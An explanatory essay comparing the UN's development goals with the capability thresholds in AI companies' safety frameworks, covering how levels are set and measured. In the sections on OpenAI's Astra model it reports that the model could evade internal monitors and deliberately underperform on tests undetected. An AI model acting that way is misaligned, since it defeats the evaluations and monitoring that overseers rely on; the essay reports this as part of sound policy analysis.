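# What the Millennium and Sustainable Development Goals suggest about AI safety thresholds

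## What are development targets and AI capability thresholds, and how do they differ?

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are two successive lists of aims, such as cutting child deaths and ending extreme poverty, to which United Nations member states attached numbers and deadlines. The MDGs ran until 2015; the SDGs replaced them and run until 2030. Since 2023, companies that develop the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, in which they name abilities they would consider dangerous in a model, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the protections they would want in place before releasing a model with such an ability.

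With both development targets and AI capability thresholds, an organisation chooses a level in advance, measures itself against it and reports the results publicly. Both began as voluntary commitments. Development targets have about twenty-five years of reports, misses and disputes over the figures, compared with about three years for AI thresholds. How much we can learn from the development record depends on how each system works and where they differ.

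### The development goals

Through the 1990s the UN held a series of conferences on children, nutrition, women and human rights, and governments came away with long lists of commitments. In 1996 a committee of aid donors at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, boiled some of these down to six goals that statisticians could monitor. The Millennium Declaration of September 2000 covered much of the same ground, and a year later the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, presented a plan for carrying it out, with a section on "the Millennium Development Goals". All 191 states then in the UN, and at least 22 international organisations, committed themselves to help achieve eight goals by 2015:

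1. eradicate extreme poverty and hunger
2. achieve universal primary education
3. promote gender equality and empower women
4. reduce child mortality
5. improve maternal health
6. combat HIV/AIDS, malaria and other diseases
7. ensure environmental sustainability
8. develop a global partnership for development

The fourth Millennium Development Goal, to reduce child mortality, does not specify an amount. Its target is to cut the under-five mortality rate by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015. The indicator, or the quantity statisticians measure, is the number of children per thousand live births who die before their fifth birthday. The baseline, or starting value, is the 1990 rate, and the deadline is 2015. A country that lost 150 children per thousand in 1990 would have to bring the figure down to 50. This requires a steady fall of about 4.3 per cent a year, so anyone with the national figures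 could tell in 2003 or 2008 whether a country was on track.

Few of the 21 MDG targets divide into separate parts as clearly as the one on child mortality. Under the eighth goal, for instance, governments pledged to "develop further" an open trading and financial system but set no quantity or date.

In 2015 all UN members adopted the SDGs, which succeeded the MDGs and set 17 goals and 169 targets for 2030. Unlike the MDGs, they apply to rich countries as well as developing ones, and they extend to climate, oceans, inequality and the quality of institutions. They are also more ambitious. Under the first MDG, governments aimed to halve the proportion of people in extreme poverty, while under the first SDG they aim to end poverty "in all its forms everywhere". By 2025 the official list had 234 indicators, with one to four for each target. The SDGs are not legally binding, and governments report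 on their own progress in what the UN calls voluntary national reviews.

### The AI safety frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its own framework in December 2023.

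The practice spread through a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that sixteen organisations had agreed to the same text, in which each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China.

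The text has eight numbered commitments. Under the central ones, each company will assess the risks of its most advanced models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. It will set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduces them, explain how it chose those thresholds, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to assign staff and resources to this work and to be open about it, except where openness would raise the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The wording on outside scrutiny is loose, since a company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

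The Seoul text sets no thresholds and leaves each company to define its own. A company may base them on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards around the model or the setting in which people use it, provided that someone can assess whether the model has breached them. The UN process, by contrast, produced one list that every government shared, so anyone could compare Benin's figures with Brazil's.

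Anthropic has revised its list most often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry, a separation it introduced when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

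The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a companion document for Californian and European law and kept the older framework as the foundation. A revision is coming. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that OpenAI needed a broader approach, and *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in late September that the company was working on rules for structured safety arguments before large training runs.

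The latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", which Google DeepMind (2025) reserves for the threats that need the strictest handling. The April update added lower "tracked" levels that trigger an earlier assessment and, according to a summary in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a higher standard of security against insiders and well-funded thieves.

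A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. It is the first common element that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found when it compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Those policies include Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

### One threshold from test to release

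OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks can be divided into five parts, much like the child mortality goal, and in 2026 the company had to use all of them.

The first piece is a feared harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it is on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second piece is the capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. The third piece is the evaluation, a test of what the model can do. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set beforehand, and it can order slower "deep dives" with human experts. It bases its finding on all the evidence together, not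 on the pass marks alone.

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access and guarding the model against theft. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome.

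On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model named Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke both. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

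The same document describes the safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task midway, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports, however, that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

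The published framework has no figure for judging whether 91.5 per cent is enough. OpenAI picks a measure and a passing level for each safeguard as the case arises, then weighs the layers together. That may well be sensible for a defence with several layers, but readers cannot check whether Astra met a target by dividing one number by another, as anyone could for a country's child mortality.

### A date against a condition

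A development target sets a level to reach by a given date. For example, a country meets the child mortality target if its child death rate in 2015 is no more than a third of its 1990 rate. A capability threshold is part of a conditional promise with no date. The developer promises to have at least a specified level of protection in place whenever a model's capability is at or above the threshold.

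A conditional promise requires no action until its condition is met. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that its models had so far been safe to deploy because, even without safeguards, they were not yet capable of posing severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. A developer in that position honours its threshold by doing nothing, so its early record is weak evidence of how it will behave once the condition is met. By contrast, if a government does nothing about child deaths, the next round of figures will show how far it is from its target.

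The developer also has some control over whether and when the condition is met. If a company trains its next model more slowly or decides not to release it, the obligation to have safeguard Y takes effect later or never. A pause is therefore the natural fallback in a safety framework. Development targets have no equivalent, because governments could not postpone the 2015 deadline and waiting only meant they had to make faster progress afterward.

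Checking compliance with a capability threshold requires measuring both the capability and the safeguard, and an error in either measurement can hide a breach. Governments and companies may also be tempted to distort the figures in opposite directions. A government would like to report that it has reached its development target, while a company with a product to sell would, other things equal, prefer to find that its model has not reached the threshold, although it may also want a reputation for powerful models.

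Development policy also uses thresholds, and AI companies also make dated promises. After the G8 summit of 2005, the International Monetary Fund treated any country with an income per head of $380 or less as eligible for debt cancellation, which is a threshold with a consequence and no deadline. The AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish frameworks by the summit in France. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. Experience with the MDGs and SDGs applies most directly to promises like these, and applying it to capability thresholds takes more argument.

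### What limits the comparison

Countries do not compete over the development goals. A country that cuts child mortality takes nothing from its neighbours, whereas a company that holds a model back for two months may lose customers to one that does not. Both leading AI frameworks account for this. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it confirms the facts, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, discloses the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit alone to the measures it recommends for the industry. The development goals needed no such provisions, so their record probably understates the strain that competition puts on AI promises.

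AI developers have more control over whether they keep their commitments than governments have over whether they meet development targets. A health ministry answers for a death rate that also depends on harvests, wars and epidemics, so it may miss a target through bad luck. A company decides whether to release a model, so releasing one without the promised safeguard is hard to attribute to anything but choice. AI developers therefore have less excuse than governments for falling short, but also more temptation to do so.

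The two also deal with different kinds of harm. A mortality rate sums up many separate events and changes gradually. A country that cuts child mortality by half instead of two-thirds has missed its target but still saved many children. The frameworks exist to prevent events that might happen once, so there is no running total to track before one happens. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, three years without one would rule out only annual chances above about 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Because models keep improving, even this overstates what can be learned from those years. Developers cannot show the outcome, so they report on their safeguards, which are means. The SDGs also have targets for means, labelled with letters instead of the numbers used for outcome targets, and researchers have found the link between those means and the outcomes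 poorly established.

AI capability thresholds also operate on much shorter cycles than development targets. The MDGs and SDGs each allowed about fifteen years, and the UN's statisticians planned thorough reviews of the SDG indicators for 2020 and 2025. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Short cycles leave outsiders little time to study a test before the next model makes it obsolete, as Astra did with ExploitBench. But companies could also use them to correct bad thresholds much more often than governments could correct bad targets.

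The most important difference for measurement may be that a child's death happens whether or not a surveyor counts it, while a model's ability to break into a computer is latent. Death registers in poor countries have large gaps, but AI testers have to draw out an ability before they can record it, using the right prompts, tools and settings and often a special version of the model that does not refuse. If they fail, the ability may be absent or the testing may have been poor. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do in the hands of others. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on purpose, could do so without its monitors noticing. A high score is thus good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it has not, and a company that wants to release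 a model usually relies on a low score.

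## How were the levels chosen, and by whom?

### A short list and a long one

In 2001 a small group of officials from the UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD quickly drew up the MDGs by merging the donors' 1996 list with the figures in the Millennium Declaration. Mark Malloch-Brown, then head of the UN Development Programme, told the Guardian in 2012 that the list had already gone to the printer when he passed the head of the UN's environment programme in a corridor. He realised that the drafters had forgotten the environment and hurried back to add a goal.

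Because so few people drafted the list, it stayed short enough for a minister or a journalist to remember, but nobody outside the group could easily correct it. The 1996 list had included access to reproductive health care, which several conservative governments opposed. The 2001 list left it out, and the UN put it back only in 2007. The drafters also set dates and quantities for poor countries, but set neither for most of what rich countries owed on aid, trade and debt under the eighth goal. William Easterly, an economist at New York University, complained at a meeting in Cape Town that officials had designed the targets from "the top down" and that no single aid agency was accountable for any of them, as NextBillion (2006) reported.

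Governments wrote the SDGs themselves. About 70 countries shared the 30 seats of an Open Working Group, which met 13 times between March 2013 and July 2014. Meanwhile, the UN ran national consultations and an online survey that drew millions of responses. A panel of eminent people appointed by the Secretary-General had suggested 12 goals and 54 targets. The governments ended up with 17 goals and 169 targets, because it was easier for a delegation to add its own concern than to remove another's.

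The open process made it hard for any government to argue that outsiders had imposed the goals, and rich countries accepted targets for their own societies. But it also made the targets less precise. When two international science councils reviewed the draft in 2015, they judged only 49 of the 169 targets well developed. Governments also promised to halve poverty "according to national definitions", so each one picks its own poverty line, and the agreement lets each set national targets that suit its circumstances.

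### Uniform percentages and unequal starting points

Jan Vandemoortele, a UN official who helped design the MDGs, has explained that the drafters projected the global trends of the 1970s and 1980s forward to 2015. This gave them a set of percentage cuts, which UN agencies, donors and campaigners then applied to every region and country.

Because percentage cuts compound, a rate that has to fall by a fraction *c* over *n* years must fall by 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*) each year, if the annual percentage cut is constant. The drafters chose 1990 as the baseline for the Millennium Development Goals, although governments only adopted them a decade later. A country that made no progress in the 1990s therefore had 15 years to make the full 25-year cut.

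| Cut from the 1990 level by 2015 | Annual fall over 25 years | Annual fall if nothing changed before 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half (extreme poverty) | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Two-thirds (child mortality) | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| Three-quarters (maternal mortality) | 5.4% | 8.8% |

To meet the target, a country with 180 child deaths per thousand births in 1990 had to reach 60, and a country with 12 had to reach 4. Both needed an average reduction of 4.3 per cent a year, but the first had to prevent 120 deaths per thousand births and the second 8. If the first country had got down only to 90, it would have missed the target despite preventing more than eleven times as many deaths per thousand births as the second had to.

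Easterly (2009), in *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*, used differences like this one to argue that the drafters could have expressed each target in several ways, that their choice was arbitrary, and that on goal after goal they picked a version that was harder for Africa, the region with the worst starting position. He did not argue that Africa was doing well on everything.

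He looked at how much countries had reduced child mortality over 25-year periods between 1960 and 2005. The death rate fell by two-thirds in only 11 per cent of the periods that began with a rate above the 1990 African median, and three times as often in periods that began below it. Countries with high mortality typically reduced it by 35 to 40 per cent, compared with 60 to 65 per cent for countries where it was already low.

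The poverty target has a similar problem, because the same growth cuts poverty by a smaller percentage in poorer countries. In a very poor country, most people are well below the poverty line, so growth brings many of them closer to it without lifting them over it. In a middle-income country, the line falls in the thin lower tail of the income distribution, so the same growth lifts a large share of the remaining poor over it. Easterly's simulation shows that 1 per cent more income cuts the poverty rate by about 0.5 per cent in the poorest countries and about 4 per cent in the richest. Cutting poverty by 2.7 per cent a year therefore takes annual income growth per person of roughly 5.5 per cent in the poorest countries and 0.7 per cent in the richest. The World Bank and the IMF calculated in 2005 that 17 of the 28 African countries they studied would need 6 per cent annual growth per person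 for a decade. Easterly examined each country's growth by decade from 1965 to 2005 and found that it exceeded 6 per cent in fewer than one in twenty cases.

The drafters set a fixed level for primary schooling, 100 per cent completion, which is hardest to reach for the countries that start furthest from it. In 2003 the World Bank described Burkina Faso as "seriously off-track", although the country was expanding its schools more than twice as fast as Western countries historically had.

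Even the wording of an indicator could affect whether a region met its target. Suppose the share of people with clean water rises from 50 to 70 per cent in one region and from 80 to 90 per cent in another. The share with clean water has grown by 40 per cent in the first region and 12.5 per cent in the second. The share without it has fallen by 40 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second, so only the second has met a target of halving that share. Statisticians normally reported the share with clean water, but the drafters set the target on the share without it. Easterly tabulated five formulations for each of six indicators. In 19 of the 30 cases, Africa's starting position would have made the target easier to meet than for other regions, but the formulations the UN used were all among the other 11.

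Percentage targets have the advantage that they can apply to every country. A country with 12 child deaths per thousand could not meet a uniform target of preventing 120 per thousand. Easterly accepts that a percentage would be the right measure if an extra death mattered less where many children were already dying, but he found nobody who had tried to defend that assumption.

Vandemoortele replied that the targets described the world as a whole and that nobody should have applied them to single regions or countries. He too thought it demoralising to label Africa a failure. His reply answers the charge against the drafters but does little to defend how people used the targets. *The Millennium Development Goals, Aid Targets, And The Costs Of Over-Expectations* notes that 42 of 47 African countries counted as off track on at least half the targets. NYU DRI's *Was Africa set up to fail on the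 Millennium Development Goals?* (2010) points out that the UN was still grading countries one by one in its messages for a 2010 summit.

The UN Millennium Project, which advised the Secretary-General on how to reach the goals, defended their ambition. It said that planners should assume the goals were feasible in any reasonably stable and well-governed country "unless technically proven otherwise", provided that governments reformed and donors gave much more. On this view, the target is meant to stimulate effort, and the lack of historical precedent is no objection to it. If so, missing the target is weak evidence of bad performance, yet the same agencies were treating misses as a sign of it.

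Later figures support part of each position. The UN's final count put child mortality in sub-Saharan Africa at 179 per thousand in 1990 and 86 in 2015. The fall of 52 per cent was well above what Easterly had found typical of high-mortality countries, but it still missed the target. For the SDGs, governments replaced the percentage target with a fixed level of at most 25 deaths per thousand in every country by 2030. Most rich countries had met it before the period began, but sub-Saharan Africa would have to cut its rate by about 7.9 per cent a year to meet it.

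### AI thresholds in words

AI developers write their own levels; no committee of officials has set them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria that a risk must meet for the company to track it: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The measurability criterion resembles the choice donors made in 1996, when they kept the commitments that statisticians could monitor. It means that an AI danger nobody knows how to test for may get no threshold.

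Most of the levels are described in words rather than numbers. OpenAI looks for capabilities that enable "meaningful increases in risk of severe harms", and how strict that is depends on what the company takes "meaningful" to mean in a given case. The few numerical levels differ between companies. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, observes that OpenAI's threshold for automated AI research requires a fivefold acceleration of progress, while Anthropic used a twofold one.

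Other industries often start from a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Britain's safety regulator, for instance, treats a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death as the most risk that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public. An AI developer could in principle set a similar limit on the yearly chance that its model leads to a mass-casualty attack.

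It is hard to estimate how much risk a model adds. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, each with a 1 per cent chance of success unaided. If a model raises that chance to 2 per cent, it adds one expected attack every ten years. If it raises the chance to only 1.1 per cent, it adds one every hundred years. Nobody has data good enough to choose between 2 per cent and 1.1 per cent.

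A capability threshold replaces the risk calculation with a question that testers can work on, such as whether the model can guide a novice through the steps. But it doesn't specify how much danger the developer is prepared to accept. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued guidance in 2025 that treats capability thresholds as the practical option while risk estimates remain immature. The guidance leaves each member to set its own levels.

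The largest attempt to find out what specialists think about AI thresholds is Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). In September and October 2024, they invited 379 people to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale. Most belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, and the rest were well-cited AI researchers. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. A public consultation ran in parallel.

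Participants generally agreed that neither companies alone nor governments alone should set thresholds. They wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, such as triggering closer scrutiny, extra safeguards or a pause. They also thought that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. The survey covered eight desirable qualities. The summary lists five as points of agreement, and being quantitative is not one of them. Most participants wanted companies to disclose breaches publicly, but they did not agree on what else companies should do about them.

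Participants agreed much less on how to pick a level. They thought thresholds needed a justification but could not agree on what should count as one, or on how many tiers there should be. They were also split over thresholds based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure and check from outside, but some thought these thresholds were easy to game and would quickly go out of date. Many saw conflicts of interest as a separate problem, because a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below its threshold.

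Schuett and colleagues warn that the questionnaire may have made thresholds look desirable, because it included questions about them but none on whether they were a suitable tool. Respondents also answered when few developers had reached a threshold of their own. Still, they objected to the current arrangement, in which a company chooses the level and then decides whether it has reached it.

### Proposals for a common limit

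In the autumn of 2026 the leading developers began asking for shared levels. In September OpenAI called for "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop" and for mandatory national rules based on capability. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same month, also called for common measurements and international standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then outlined a law with risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the whole field.

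Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A lower score is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors where the company stands, and suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

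On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, turned this into a general proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in charge is a reason both to keep building AI and "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post gives no figure for that threshold and does not explain who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of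 the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised the idea, but he objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage when it practises solving problems and writing code.

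*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that a developer could easily worsen its loss figure without weakening the model, and that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models drift from what people intend. He would add measures of finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

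Easterly's argument applies well to AI thresholds. Even when a limit is uniform, the choice of indicator determines who reaches it first. A cap on perplexity would bind a company that invests mainly in pretraining before one that relies on reinforcement learning, just as a target framed around people without water favoured regions where most people already had it. Neither company's preference need be self-serving, and Kaplan's wider set of measures would also cover developers that rely on reinforcement learning. Still, whoever drafts a common limit should first work out where each developer would stand under the alternatives. Easterly found no sign that the MDG drafters had done this for regions.

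### When the author is also the party bound

For the development goals, the number of authors created a trade-off between focus and ownership. A few officials wrote the Millennium Development Goals, a short list that governments had little part in, while 193 governments wrote the Sustainable Development Goals, which were their own but made a very long list. This trade-off has little bearing on current AI safety frameworks because each company drafts its own. OpenAI tracks three categories of danger and Anthropic has four thresholds, and neither company had to bargain with anyone over them.

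The way drafters treated their own obligations does carry over to AI. The institutions behind the MDGs drew most of their money from rich countries, and they left the rich countries' duties vague. When governments wrote the SDGs for themselves, they let each government define poverty. In November, Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. For the same danger at the same time, the company thus chose a wait about four to six times longer for everyone than for itself alone.

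Competition may explain the whole gap, since a company loses ground only if it waits alone. Outsiders cannot distinguish this motive from ordinary leniency towards oneself. Either way, a level that a developer sets alone is likely to be lower than the one it thinks right, and the thresholds in a safety framework are best read as a compromise between limiting danger and protecting market position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies the point to Amodei personally, asking why the head of the company that is winning the race should set its pace.

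The MDGs showed that letting outsiders set the levels is also risky. Outsiders may know too little about the starting positions of those bound by a target, and developers know far more about their models than any ministry does. The survey respondents preferred several kinds of author, which is a reasonable answer to both problems, though the SDGs suggest that it will produce longer and looser texts. The Seoul commitments already fit that pattern. Sixteen companies could agree on them partly because the text contained no levels.

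OpenAI's November proposal would have the laboratories agree on limits among themselves. That would remove the competitive reason for setting a level too low, at least among those that sign. But the companies would still be writing their own obligations, and nobody has yet proposed a number for the first limit, which is the hardest part of the agreement.

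## Do the indicators measure what the goals and thresholds are about?

### Water and schooling

Under the seventh Millennium Development Goal, governments promised to halve the proportion of people without "sustainable access to safe drinking-water" between 1990 and 2015. Measuring safety directly requires testing the water for germs and chemicals, which hardly any country did on a national scale. Household surveys did record where people got their water. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN agency for children, jointly monitored the target by counting the people who used an "improved" source, meaning one whose construction should keep contamination out. Piped water, boreholes, protected wells and springs, and rainwater counted as improved, but open wells, rivers and water carts did not.

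In 2012 the two agencies reported that the world had met the target in 2010, five years early. They also cautioned that they had probably overestimated the number of people with safe water, as *Association of Supply Type with Fecal Contamination of Source Water* notes.

*Global Access to Safe Water* (Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram, 2012) estimated the size of the error using the only nationally representative water tests then available, from a WHO and UNICEF survey of 2004 and 2005. The survey sampled about 1,600 improved sources in each of five countries and tested them for bacteria that indicate faecal contamination. In Jordan 99.9 per cent of piped supplies passed, against 77 per cent in Nigeria. Among improved sources other than household pipes, 55 per cent passed in Ethiopia and 34 per cent in Nicaragua. All of these sources had counted equally towards the target. The paper then used national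 statistics, such as income and rainfall, to predict contamination in other countries.

| | Official count | Adjusted for contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people without safe water, 1990 | 23% | 37% |
| Target for 2015 | 12% | 18% |
| Share without safe water, 2010 | 11% | 28% |
| Fall since 1990 | 52% | 24% |
| People without safe water, 2010 | 783 million | 1.8 billion |

Adjusting for water contamination raised both the baseline and the 2010 count of people without safe water, and cut the measured progress by more than half. A family that moved from a river to a contaminated borehole left the official count but stayed in the adjusted one.

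These estimates are rough. The model for improved sources other than household pipes uses data from four countries. Nobody had trend data, so Onda and colleagues assumed that each type of source was as dirty in 1990 as in 2004. If water utilities got better at treating water during that time, the true progress was larger than estimated.

*Global assessment of exposure to faecal contamination through drinking water* (Bain, Cronk and colleagues, 2014) used far more evidence, 345 studies with 133,460 water samples, and also estimated that 1.8 billion people were exposed. About 1.1 billion of them drank water with more than ten of the indicator bacteria per 100 millilitres, which is at least a "moderate" risk. The two papers are less independent than they look, because they share two authors and used the same seven national statistics to fill gaps in the data. Still, both estimates would need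 to have very large errors for the world to have met a target for safe water by 2010.

The official indicator did give some information about water safety. *Fecal Contamination of Drinking-Water in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Bain, Cronk and colleagues, 2014), a review of water tests, found that improved sources give some protection but don't ensure clean water. Onda and colleagues also concede that there was no credible alternative when the UN drew up the goals. But a government got no credit for making people safer by chlorinating a dirty piped supply, and it could move closer to the target by drilling a borehole and never testing the water.

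For the SDGs, the UN changed the indicator to "safely managed" water, which must come from an improved source at the home, be available when people need it, and be free from faecal and priority chemical contamination. In the UN's final MDG count, 91 per cent of people used improved sources in 2015. The first estimate of safely managed water for the same year was 71 per cent. The data for the better indicator were much worse at first, and WHO and UNICEF could produce national figures for only 96 countries, home to about a third of the world's people. By 2024 the global estimate was 74 per cent, with 2.1 billion people still without safely managed water.

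In education, the indicators matched the MDG target fairly well, but the target missed the purpose of the goal. Governments had promised schooling, when parents presumably wanted their children to learn. The target was universal primary completion, which the UN tracked mainly by enrolment and by the share of pupils who reached the last grade. Enrolment in developing regions rose from 83 per cent in 2000 to 91 per cent in 2015. But UNESCO, the UN's education agency, estimated in 2014 that 250 million children of primary school age could not read or do basic arithmetic, and that 130 million of them were in school. Under the SDGs, the main indicator is the share of children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics at three stages of school.

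### How the UN grades its indicators

With the SDGs, governments agreed on many targets before anyone knew how to measure them. The statisticians responsible for the indicators dealt with this openly, by sorting them into three tiers:

- Tier I: an agreed method exists, and at least half the countries in every relevant region regularly produce data.
- Tier II: an agreed method exists, but too few countries regularly produce data.
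- Tier III: no agreed method exists.

In 2016 about 39 per cent of the indicators had no agreed method, and only about a third had good data coverage. By mid-2020 every indicator had a method, partly because statisticians had developed new methods and partly because they had replaced or deleted some indicators that lacked one. In 2025, five years before the goals' deadline, the UN reported good coverage for almost 70 per cent.

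The tiers show which figures have reliable coverage, but not whether an indicator fits its target. The old "improved source" indicator had a clear definition and survey data from nearly everywhere, so it would have been placed in the top tier. Some current indicators also don't fit their targets. One target is to expand the number of scholarships for students from developing countries, but its indicator is the amount of aid money spent on scholarships. If universities raise their fees, the indicator can rise while the number of students on scholarships falls.

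OpenAI's measurability criterion takes the opposite approach to the UN. The UN's way seems better to methodical readers of a safety framework because, when a danger stays on the list with a bad grade for measurability, they can at least see where somebody needs to develop a test.

### From exam questions to a laboratory bench

Nobody can measure directly whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, so developers rely on proxies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of six companies and finds that they use slight variations on one core threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

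That comparison needs a baseline, and in May 2025 the companies used different ones. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. A baseline that moves forward each year can hide a growing danger, because each new model may add little to what the last one offered even as the total help available to an attacker keeps rising. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it gradually becomes a less accurate measure of what an attacker could do without the new model.

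"Significantly" is as vague as OpenAI's "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that it is unclear which combination of evidence would. The threshold would therefore belong in Tier III under the UN's rules.

The easiest proxy to use is a knowledge test. In benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a model answers questions written by specialists about laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments. A developer can run such a test in hours and repeat it for every model. The leading models already outscore human experts. But the questions are in technical language that a novice might not know how to use, and someone who gets a correct answer still has several steps to complete before an experiment works.

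Expert-graded tasks come a step closer to measuring what the thresholds are about. Specialists may probe a model for dangerous advice, or they may score plans that non-experts have written with and without its help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which people with access to the model scored about two and a half times as high on their plans as people with only the internet. Partly because of such evidence, Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, and it switched on stronger safeguards. Trials like this still leave out the hands-on work, since graders can judge only the written plan.

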